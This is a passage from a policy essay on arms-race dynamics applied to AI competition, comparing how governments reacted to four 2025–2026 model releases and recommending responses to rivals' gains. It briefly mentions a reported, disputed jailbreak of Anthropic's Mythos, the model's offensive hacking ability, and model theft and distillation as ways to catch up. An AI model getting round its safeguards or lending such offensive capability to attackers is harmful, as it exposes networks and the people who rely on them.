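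The other reason is that a race in numbers takes a growing share of a country's money and young men. Governments must keep stirring up hostility to justify this, and the public may eventually find war easier to bear than further preparation. In a race in quality, new weapons mostly replace old ones, so spending need not rise. British naval spending fell during the change to ironclads and again during the change to dreadnoughts. Scientists and officials do most of the competing, and governments don't need to stir up public hostility.

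Huntington also thought that a race is most dangerous near its beginning. When a state starts to build up, its rival may attack to stop it. If the rival instead does nothing for several years and then tries frantically to catch up, the state that has gained the lead may attack before the lead disappears. Britain and France did little about German rearmament in the early 1930s and then rushed to catch up. If both sides get through these moments, each comes to expect the other's yearly increases, and this expectation is calming. He therefore considered a prompt response safer than a late one.

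Huntington's list of thirteen races seems to support his argument. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, it added notes on how each race ended. Five ended in war after an average of about five years, three ended in arms control after about eleven, and four faded away after about twenty. The American-Soviet race was still going. But a race that ends in war is short partly because the war cuts it off. The five also belong to only two wars, the same problem that undermined Wallace's figures, and four of them were races against Nazi Germany or imperial Japan, which wanted conquests that no balance of arms would have satisfied. The Federation also classed the Anglo-German naval race as having faded away, though Britain and Germany went to war two years later. Huntington's argument is plausible, but thirteen cases chosen and labeled in this way can't establish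 it.

Jennings gives it qualified support. He found that the American-Soviet competition had shifted from numbers toward technology after the early 1950s, while the burden on both populations fell, and he expected the competition to continue without war. It did, but nuclear weapons gave both sides an overwhelming reason to avoid war whether they competed in numbers or technology.

Huntington thought a technical lead in weapons was seldom decisive, partly because building a useful number of them takes years after the design is finished, which gives news time to leak and the rival time to start its own program. A developer can run a finished AI model on thousands of existing chips within days, so the delay that protected the laggard in 1958 is mostly gone. Rival AI developers may still tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time, as the four months between o1 and R1 suggest.

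### The case against action-reaction

Wohlstetter concluded from the Soviet build-up that there had been no race, since the two sides were moving in different directions. Two large government histories reached similar conclusions. As Costlow and colleagues report, a classified RAND Corporation study finished in 1973 found that the superpowers' reactions to each other were sluggish and too varied for any general model to cover. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 found that responses were selective and slow, and that budgets, organizations and national habits of thought shaped them.

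Trachtenberg and colleagues build on this work. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, favors modernizing American nuclear forces and expanding missile defense. *A Misleading Metaphor* has three authors, one at the Institute and the others at the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, two conservative think tanks. Much of the newer evidence in the Institute's study comes from interviews with more than a dozen former officials and scholars, many of whom had run the programs it discusses. These affiliations and sources do not make the history wrong, but they do affect which claim the writers chose to attack, namely that the United States leads and others follow closely and in kind. Most of their objections do not rule out a looser pattern, in which responses come late or take a different form.

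The history of missile defense is strong evidence against expecting restraint in one area to bring restraint in general. The United States accepted strict limits on defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, expecting the reaction that McNamara had predicted. Henry Kissinger told the Senate that the treaty reduced the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles, but the Soviets kept adding them. William Odom, a former head of the National Security Agency, concluded from a later account by a Soviet defense official involved in the talks that the treaty had allowed the Soviets more offensive weapons than they would otherwise have had, because it saved them the cost of defenses.

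The history of missiles with multiple warheads fits a pattern of action and reaction. In the 1960s the Soviets began to build a missile defense around Moscow, and American planners feared that it would spread across the country. One American response was to put several warheads on each missile, each able to strike a separate target, so that the defense would have too many to stop. The United States tested the system in 1968 and deployed it in 1970. McNamara had said the Soviets would respond to an American defense in the same way, by improving their offense. The Soviets then copied the American weapon, testing their own version in 1973 and deploying it around 1975. Each step took roughly five years.

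Even the multiple-warhead program was only partly a reaction. Multiple warheads also let the Air Force cover more targets after McNamara capped its missiles at 1,000. The United States kept deploying them after the 1972 treaty had removed most of the defenses they were meant to defeat, because by then the program had other supporters. The United States came to regret the result, since Soviet missiles with several accurate warheads each could threaten its own missiles in their silos.

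This history also weakens the claim that the Soviet build-up of the 1970s shows that restraint fails to make a rival hold back. The United States limited its defenses and its number of missiles but multiplied its warheads, so Soviet planners had little reason to see its policy as restraint.

The Institute's study cites stronger evidence for the rapid-gain hypothesis than its critics do. Research for the Pentagon in 1995, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, found that the Soviets did respond to American "qualitative technological advances", but that their growth in numbers came mainly from a huge arms industry that needed steady orders. If that is right, the Soviet Union reacted to jumps in technology and increased its numbers largely out of habit. This is the closest the Cold War record comes to a direct comparison of reactions to large and small gains, although the match is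 inexact because an advance in quality can be small.

China is harder to judge. Costlow and colleagues point out that its arsenal stayed small when the American arsenal was at its largest and expanded only after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80 percent. They conclude that Xi Jinping's own decisions explain the growth better than anything the United States did. This timing is a serious problem for any model in which states react in proportion to a rival's numbers. But Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan argued in 2023 that Chinese strategists worry less about the number of American warheads than about accurate conventional weapons, which might destroy most of a small arsenal, and missile defenses, which might stop the rest. The United States left the missile defense treaty in 2002 and improved both capabilities for years afterward. On this account, China was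 reacting slowly to the fear that the United States would become able to disarm it. The timing fits both explanations, because Xi decided when to expand the arsenal but may have been acting on that older fear.

### The cases that nobody remembers

The *Dreadnought*, Sputnik and multiple warheads are famous because rivals reacted to them. When rivals don't react to a gain, there is no crisis and historians write little about it, so anyone who reasons from well-known cases will overestimate how often rivals respond. Suppose there were 100 jumps in military technology and rivals matched 20 of them. If historians remember all 20 but only 5 of the other 80, then 20 of the 25 remembered cases involve matching. Someone relying on those cases would conclude that rivals matched 80 percent of jumps, when they matched 20 percent.

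Examples of unanswered gains are easy to find. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, and the United States never built one as large. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo that can cross an ocean, and the United States has copied neither. Costlow and colleagues cite estimates that Russia has about 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200, a gap that has lasted for decades. But they chose these examples to discredit the idea that rivals react to each other's gains, so their list is no more representative than the famous cases in which rivals did.

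Selection can also work the other way, because a rival may match a jump so fast that people forget it happened. Huntington quotes a British military historian who thought that naval supremacy had briefly passed to France in the age of the first ironclads, and that almost nobody in either country remembered it.

A fair test of how rivals react to capability gains would choose the gains by size, before looking at the reactions. AI Impacts' list of technological jumps comes close to this, though it too probably favors famous inventions. Rivals matched the atomic bomb in four years and the intercontinental missile in about two. But the Soviet bomb project began during the war, before the first American test, and the American missile program was well under way before the first Soviet missile flew. In both cases the rival had already decided to build the weapon, and the jump mainly led it to work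 faster.

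## How governments and publics have reacted to rivals' AI gains

Large AI gains have been too rare for anyone to list them by size and count the reactions, but four releases from 2025 and 2026 can be compared on equal terms: DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. R1, Mythos and K3 are well known partly because governments talked about them. GLM-5.2, a more ordinary release, gives some idea of what happens when a release draws little reaction.

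This section examines how far each release departed from trend, whom it surprised, how officials responded and how long they took. It classifies their responses as matching, defense, denial or negotiation. It separates measures that took effect from officials' statements and threats, since a minister can voice alarm quickly and with little effort. It also separates them from commentators' opinions, which are easier to find than officials' and usually more dramatic. The delay is counted from the public release because outsiders rarely know when a developer finished a model.

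### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for output. A report that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $5.6 million caused the most alarm.

That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report acknowledged that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

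Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month that V3's cost was at best in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of a given level of capability normally falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Normal progress since then would make an equally capable model three to four times cheaper, and Amodei allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker. On that basis, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet, or about $5 million if Sonnet cost $40 million.

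Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chips, so figures from other sources are a useful check on his conclusion. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, cost more than $100 million. V3 cost about 18 times less. If costs fall fourfold each year, a drop of that size takes 2.1 years, and V3 came about 2.3 years after GPT-4 finished training. V3 was also the better model, which might put it some months ahead of the trend. Both calculations are loose, but at this rate, getting the cost wrong by a factor of two would change the result by only six months, so the evidence doesn't support a jump of several years.

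Investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model as if it were a sudden gain in capability. On January 27, a week after its release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Little of the information was new. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November and published the cost of its V3 model in December. The investor Marc Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the comparison fits in a way he probably didn't intend, since Sputnik also surprised a public that had not been following the preparations.

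President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day US technology stocks fell. The quickest measures were defensive. Within about three weeks, Italy's data protection authority had acted against the app, and Taiwan, Australia and several American states had barred it from government devices, mostly because DeepSeek sends users' data to China. Those governments were responding to the app's sudden popularity, and they might have done the same about a popular Chinese app with no advanced AI.

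New limits on China's access to chips took longer. In April 2025, eleven weeks after R1's release, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American export rules. Officials had been tightening those rules since 2022, so R1 may have sped up the decision without causing it. The administration agreed to allow H20 sales again that summer, and in December it said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

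The US government had little reason to match R1, because American companies already had equivalent models. But the country lacked a popular American model that anyone could download. In July 2025, six months after R1, the White House's AI Action Plan attempted a kind of matching by calling for leading open models "founded on American values". Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, on January 21, the day after R1 came out. A project of that size takes much longer than a day to arrange, so classifying reactions by date alone would wrongly count Stargate as a response to R1.

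### Claude Mythos as seen from Beijing

Mythos is the only one of the four releases in which the leader made the gain and the laggard had to respond. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of mostly American companies access for defensive work.

Analysts still disagree about whether Mythos was a jump or part of a lasting acceleration on general measures of capability. The gain in hacking looked large to officials who had tested the model. techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that the British government wrote on April 15 that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model its AI Security Institute had assessed. Chinese officials could not run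 such tests and had to judge the model from what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish.

Chinese commentators mostly believed the company. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from that week, describes the mood in the technology press as slightly grudging respect, although Amodei is probably the American AI executive most openly hostile to the Chinese government. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC thought the country would be at a disadvantage because its security companies could not use Mythos to improve their products and would not receive the information about flaws that Glasswing's members were sharing. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software, so the flaws would have to be found and patched without that information, and they would stay exposed for longer.

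Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, pointed out that Chinese developers had been able to study the best American models because anyone could pay to use them. If the leaders stopped selling their best models, developers who are behind could no longer train on the models' answers or easily find out how the models solve problems. A leader that makes a jump and keeps it private may therefore provoke its rivals while making the jump harder for them to match.

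The most official-sounding commentary came from Li Yan, who runs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) called Glasswing an exclusive club and said that independent technology was now a matter of China's "fundamental national interests". Li also saw an opportunity for China to show that it could govern AI better than the United States. The article shows which arguments were acceptable in Beijing, but Li didn't announce a program or a budget.

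Officials did less and acted more slowly. The earliest clear measure came from Hong Kong, which has its own banking regulator. On April 20, thirteen days after the announcement, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority said it would introduce a framework for testing how well banks recover from cyberattacks, as Murdoch and Ngui (2026) report in *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*. Regulators elsewhere in Asia, who have no rivalry with the United States, took similar steps, such as when South Korea's financial supervisor met banks' security staff to review the risks. These regulators were adapting to a danger, and the nationality of the company that had created it made little difference.

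In Beijing the signs of a reaction were mainly verbal, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* collects several. In June a vice minister of China's main planning agency spoke of managing AI risks and strengthening prevention. On July 7 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Later that month President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, though he also praised openness.

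The report about foreign access suggests a different kind of matching, since Chinese regulators were considering copying the American restrictions before China had an equivalent model to restrict. Four ChinaTalk writers forecast what Beijing would do once a Chinese developer had one. Three put the chance of a staged release, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, at 45 to 65 percent. The fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model secret, at 45 percent, since a model is easier to hide than the mines and factories China concealed during the Cold War. These are guesses by well-informed outsiders, and they differ a good deal.

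The strongest evidence of fear is secondhand. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarizes a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese officials saw Anthropic's Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented being shut out even from ordinary use. According to the report, they were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies to use if Washington acted first. Anthropic doesn't operate in China, so a penalty would have had little effect on it.

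China's threatened penalties depended on American policy rather than on a further gain in American AI. The same article describes a case in which China did retaliate. In June the Pentagon added the Chinese companies Alibaba and BYD to a list of firms it links to the military, and China then restricted exports to two American rare-earth companies. A government can identify who imposed a sanction and respond in kind, but responding in kind to a new model is much harder unless the government has a model of its own.

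China's investment in AI was already rising before Mythos, though it is the most obvious candidate for an attempt to match it. In February 2025, fourteen months before Mythos, Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI computing. The state had set up a 60-billion-yuan AI fund the month before. In June 2026 a founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model equal to Mythos by the end of the year, but he was describing where existing work was heading. There is no public evidence of spending above those plans or of a project that began after April, and one or the other would be needed to show that Mythos increased the effort. Mythos clearly raised the threat that Chinese officials perceived, but its effect on how hard China tried to catch up is unknown.

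### The June order on Mythos and Fable

The American government reacted to Mythos more forcefully than the Chinese government did. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop offering Mythos and another of its models, Fable 5, to anyone who was not a US national. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attributed the order to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, rather than to a wish to deny China the models. Anthropic denied that there was a jailbreak. According to Techyes (2026), Semafor reported that the White House had also acted out of fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the White House did not confirm this.

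If the jailbreak was the real reason for the order, the order was a safety measure and would have made sense even if China had no AI industry. If the real reason was the suspected Chinese access, the order was meant to deny China access and protect an American lead. The government wasn't responding to a Chinese gain in either case, so although the order is the most drastic measure in this series of events, it can't count for or against either hypothesis.

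By July the US government had reversed itself again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the changes to several concerns, including Chinese access, uncertainty about what the technology can do, and distrust of the companies that make it. The administration had also been quarreling with Anthropic since earlier in the year, which makes the motive even harder to isolate.

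Fortune (2026) pointed out in the same month that customers who lost access to American models under the order could switch to open ones, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which no government can withdraw once people have downloaded them. If many switched, the order would have reduced the American lead in customers, even though it was meant to preserve the country's lead in capability.

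### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June 2026, two months after Mythos, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. ChinaTalk found no sign that Chinese officials had examined the model closely beforehand, and public accounts of that summer don't connect any American measure with it. GLM-5.2 continued a steady run of Chinese releases, each somewhat better than the last. Of the four cases, it is the best example of a gain that people noticed but didn't act on.

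The absence of an American reaction to GLM-5.2 is weak evidence for the small-gain hypothesis, because it fits equally well with the possibility that nobody senior was paying attention. Officials may have discussed the model in private and decided that it needed no response, or they may have been busy with Anthropic. Determining which happened would require knowing whether threat assessments rose after the release, and governments keep those secret.

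Kimi K3 had a different reception, though it was probably not a jump either. Moonshot AI released it in July, and by mid-September it had fallen from third place to ninth on a widely used index, which would not have happened if it had been a year ahead of the frontier.

Even so, within weeks the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. According to The Next Web, he was threatening developers found to have stolen intellectual property, which in practice meant distilling American models. China's commerce ministry replied that it would take "all necessary measures". Chinese regulators seem to have allowed K3's release as easily as GLM-5.2's, though they were reportedly considering restrictions at the time.

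Bessent's threat fits poorly with the small-gain hypothesis. The hypothesis allows for more alarm after an on-trend gain, but a threat of sanctions goes beyond alarm, even if it stops short of action. The stated grievance was copying, which would apply as much to a poor model as to a good one, but American officials had complained about copying before K3. The difference this time was that the product could compete. The threat seems to fit better with the hypothesis that small gains add up, with officials reacting when a series of ordinary improvements took a rival across a line they cared about. We can only guess which line that was, though it may have been just a place in the top three.

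On November 16 the US Commerce Department went further and restricted remote access to advanced chips, making it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power in other countries. This was a form of denial, and it came about four months after K3. But the loophole had existed for years, the administration was in the middle of a political controversy over Nvidia, and Bessent was also complaining that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. As with the June order, there are more plausible causes than cases to test them against, so it would be rash to attribute the rule to any one release.

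### The September summit and the November dialogue

The United States and China also negotiated. In May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump visited Xi in Beijing. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported the following week that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. K3 was not yet public, so it can't have caused the decision to talk. Mythos may have contributed, but the two governments had planned the visit before April and had already discussed AI, including at a meeting in Geneva in 2024. Later that year, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

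The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session, which came more than five months after Mythos.

At the summit itself, the two sides agreed to hold another session in November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents that involve AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as CBS News reported. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither government had said which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other. (The title uses Trump's preferred name for AI, which the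 White House said the two leaders had adopted. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the same agreement, still calls it artificial intelligence.)

The United States and China each attributed the talks to the other's worry about falling behind. Trump told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In July, Chinese state media and commentators had said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Each side could therefore enter talks while telling its public that it was winning. This makes talks easier to start but offers of restraint harder to trust, since each side already believes the other is asking for a pause out of weakness.

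Bessent described the aims more modestly on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped to prevent misunderstandings and to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next", 2026) that the two countries should go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

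Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the new American rule on remote chip access. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule, but the meeting went ahead. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control.

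The next day Bessent announced something more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then one that covers "major military actions". An agreement about any military decision would rule out defenses that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react, while one about major actions might restrict almost nothing except starting a war. The agreement appeared in none of the written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody can check which version the leaders accepted.

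It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed November 27 as the date, and on November 24 Caixin still described the session as due that month. No report that it was held or postponed seems to have appeared by December 5, and no results are public. The two governments may have met quietly, as they did in September, when the Chinese ministry mentioned the first session several days after it happened. The only verifiable result so far of six months of diplomacy on AI is an agreement to open a channel.

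Governments also continued their other responses while negotiating. Within one week in November, the United States tightened its limits on chips, its president discussed AI safety with Xi, and its Treasury secretary told an interviewer that American companies needed to keep their lead. The secretary saw no contradiction between competing and agreeing on human control. A coding scheme that allowed one response per government would miss most of these responses.

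### What people say they would do

Surveys and war games can separate the effect of a rival's AI gains from other causes, because the researcher decides what the rival has done. Their weakness is that participants don't face the consequences of their answers.

Chance can't explain the rise from 39 to 53 percent in the Gallup poll on AI-enabled weapons. Even if Gallup had put each question to only half the sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, or a little more after weighting. A rival's program therefore turned minority support into a narrow majority, but nearly half of Americans remained unpersuaded, so a public will not necessarily demand a matching weapon as soon as it hears of a rival's.

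In the same survey, 80 percent of Americans said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Perhaps many people who would match a rival's weapons see regulating the companies as a separate issue. Politicians who cite the race as a reason for less regulation assume the two are connected.

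The political scientist Michael Horowitz found much the same effect nearly a decade earlier, in experiments that varied what respondents read about autonomous weapons. His *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports that Americans became significantly more willing to develop such weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might do so. They also became more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. The reaction therefore predates ChatGPT and the constant news coverage of competition with China that followed.

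Like Gallup, Horowitz didn't vary how quickly the rival had made its gain. Someone who supports matching might be responding to the rival's capability, its intentions or its breaking of a taboo. The answers suggest that people generally tend to support matching, but they don't show whether a jump strengthens that tendency.

A small change to the question would fix this. Every respondent could read that China has an AI system able to shut down parts of the American power grid. Half would read that China reached this level gradually, as experts predicted, and half that it did so two years earlier than they predicted. The capability is the same in both versions, so any difference in support for matching it would come from the speed. With a sample the size of Gallup's, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of five points. They could also let respondents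 choose between matching the capability, protecting the grid, restricting chips and negotiating, because a question only about building the weapon can't measure support for the other responses.

War games come closer to the conditions of a sudden breakthrough and give players more choices. In *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers developed to explore possible AI futures, teams play governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research investments over several rounds as AI advances toward systems that could transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games that they and others ran over four years. Races between teams were destabilizing, and unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game. Teams often reached international agreements, but these tended to be fragile.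 Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a lead was worth little if a rival could steal it.

*AI 2027* also forecast that the response would be theft. In its scenario, published in April 2025 and informed by around 25 tabletop exercises, an American company pulls ahead by automating AI research, and China catches up by stealing its model. Theft of this kind is a way to match a rival's gain without the effort showing up in a budget. It also goes further than distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

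Neither project strictly tests the hypotheses. *Intelligence Rising*'s facilitators looked for recurring patterns, and they didn't assign some groups a small gain and others a large one under otherwise identical conditions. The players also know that they are in a game about powerful AI, while a real official is busy with budgets and other problems and may not notice that a rival's advance matters. Players are therefore likely to react more quickly than real governments, and the record since 2025 suggests that they do.

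### The four releases and the two hypotheses

These four cases support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, the size of each gain is tied to who made it. The three Chinese releases (R1, GLM-5.2 and K3) were on or near trend and came from the laggard, while the one plausible jump, Mythos, came from the leader. The US government had no need to match the Chinese releases because American companies already had something as good or better, so its failure to do so is little evidence of how governments respond to small gains. Second, only Mythos gave a government a reason to match a jump, and that government had already been investing heavily for more than a year.

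Reactions also depended on how large people perceived a gain to be. R1's training cost was roughly on trend, but R1 caused the largest public shock of the four because most of those who reacted were not comparing the cost with a trend. Both hypotheses assume that decision-makers can tell a small gain from a large one.

| Release | Size and surprise | Official response and delay | Small-gain hypothesis | Rapid-gain hypothesis |
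|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Cost roughly on trend; investors and the public very surprised | Defense within three weeks (bans on the app); denial after eleven weeks (H20 license), later reversed; a call for American open models after six months | Against, if officials knew the gain was small; otherwise no test | Weak support, if they thought it was a jump: they did a little matching, but late |
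| Claude Mythos, April 2026, seen from Beijing | Large in hacking, disputed elsewhere; strong surprise | Defense in Hong Kong after thirteen days; agreement to talk after about six weeks; draft sanctions, held in reserve | No test | Unproven: alarm is well attested, but no new program is visible and investment was already rising |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Apparently on trend; little surprise | None in public | Consistent, though officials may not have been paying attention | No test |
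| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Briefly near the frontier, probably no jump; moderate surprise | Threat of sanctions within weeks; limits on remote chip access after four months, with several other possible causes | Mixed: mostly words at first, but a threat goes beyond a changed view of the rival | No test |

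## How a state should choose its response

A government that hears of a rival's gain usually knows little about it, and some responses do much more harm than others if it has misjudged the gain. If it strengthens its networks and the gain turns out to be a measurement error, it has spent some money but its networks are safer. If it starts a crash program to match the gain, it has spent far more, and its rival may have started one in response. If it attacks the rival, it can't undo the attack. A sensible government therefore begins with the responses that do the least harm if its estimate is wrong, and requires better evidence before considering the others.

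A state also needs a default response for when the evidence is unclear. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts American analysts into three camps. Sprinters expect human-level AI soon and think the country that builds it first will probably keep its lead permanently. Marathoners expect AI to spread through the economy one sector at a time, and skeptics expect something like the dot-com bubble. A sprinter might scrap a new fighter aircraft to pay for data centers, which would be an expensive mistake if human-level AI did not arrive. A skeptic who turned out to be wrong would have to catch up at even greater cost. Webster recommends the marathoners' approach because a government can scale it up or down. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought human-level AI was unlikely in the near term. The pace of AI progress in 2026 makes that assumption less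 safe, so a government that takes his advice should check its assumptions several times a year.

### After a small gain

The government should start by recording what the rival's best models can do on a given date, and which tasks would hurt the government most if the rival could perform them. It should compare every later gain with this baseline instead of with the rival's last release, so that it can see how small gains add up. A rival that gains an extra month on the trend every quarter will be six months ahead of the trend after six quarters. The list of tasks matters as much as the trend, because a rival that stays exactly on trend still gets closer to performing every task on the list.

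A fixed baseline becomes outdated, though. After two years, its list of dangers may include some that better defenses have removed and omit others that nobody had thought of. The government can reset the baseline only at the end of a review and with a written explanation, so that nobody resets it by accident.

Officials should also decide in advance when they will reconsider. They might hold a review every six months, and an extra one if the rival gets six months above the fixed line or if one more doubling of its time horizon would bring a listed task within reach. One doubling takes about 3.6 months at the current pace, so the second trigger works only if officials can protect the systems concerned in less time than that. In the 1960s, American officials kept revising their estimate of how many missiles the Soviets would stop at, and a number written down in 1965 would have been harder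 to revise. Triggers can force a decision at a bad moment, and a rival who learns of them can stay just below them. The government can reduce both problems by keeping the numbers secret and by requiring only a review, not a particular response, when a trigger is met.

Between reviews, the government should continue its planned work, which already allows for ordinary gains. But a plan can be out of date even when the rival is on trend, because the trend may have sped up since the plan was made. A ministry that planned a two-year network upgrade when horizons were doubling every seven months would have expected the rival's horizon to grow about elevenfold in that time, but at today's pace the horizon will grow about a hundredfold.

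Lastly, officials should avoid sounding alarmed in public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a state that races may convince its rivals that they have to race too, and public alarm could have some of the same effect. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work.) *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which gives the United States a reason not to persuade it to race. But legislators won't fund defenses against a danger they haven't heard of, and the companies that run power grids can't prepare for it, so the government should brief both directly and in detail.

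### After a jump

A jump calls for faster work in a set order: verify the gain, protect what it exposes, open a channel to the rival, and only then decide on matching, denial or anything stronger. The usual objection is that the rival can exploit its lead while the government checks. A simple calculation shows which responses can wait. Let p be the chance that the jump is real, t the weeks that verification takes, D the weekly cost of delay if the jump is real, and W the cost of responding to a jump that isn't. If verification settles the question, the government should wait for it when

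p × D × t < (1 − p) × W

Suppose verifying a rival's capability jump takes four weeks and each week of delay does 1 unit of harm. Needless patching and monitoring might waste 1 unit, so the government should start them at once if the jump is more than 20 percent likely to be real. A needless crash program might waste 20 units, so the government should wait for verification unless the jump is more than 83 percent likely to be real. These numbers are invented, but almost any realistic ones would justify protection at a much lower probability than a crash program. The example also favors the crash program by assuming that delay does equal harm in both cases. Four weeks is about 5 percent of an eighteen-month program, whereas an attacker can do a great deal of damage to an unpatched network in that time.

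Officials should begin verification by asking domestic developers whether they already have an unreleased model with the same capability. If one does, the state has no gap to close, and officials can use that model to find out what the rival's could do to their country. If none does and the rival keeps its model private, officials may be unable to verify the capability for months, so they should set a deadline and then decide on the evidence they have.

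Early contact with the rival can correct mistaken beliefs with little effort. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. A government can ask what the new model is for and say which uses it would treat as hostile. But asking may reveal what the government's spies know, and the rival can use talks to stall. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no published rules on what either side must report. A government should still send the message, and keep protecting its systems while it waits for a reply.

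### Defensive adaptation: the December 2026 cryptography disclosure

The US government took protective steps of this kind in December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two American companies announced on December 5 that they had made their findings separately while testing unreleased models. They had already told the government. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers.

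No public evidence shows that a rival has made the same discovery. But two companies made it independently, so a third could, and they note in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that US agencies expect such capabilities to reach criminals and adversaries. A government in this position can choose its response without knowing how far its rival has got, as long as the rival might plausibly make the discovery before the old systems are out of use.

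Three days before the companies' announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new post-quantum standards immediately, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency told them to list everything that depends on the old cryptography, require post-quantum cryptography in purchases, and plan to replace hardware that they can't update. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also told them to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix at once.

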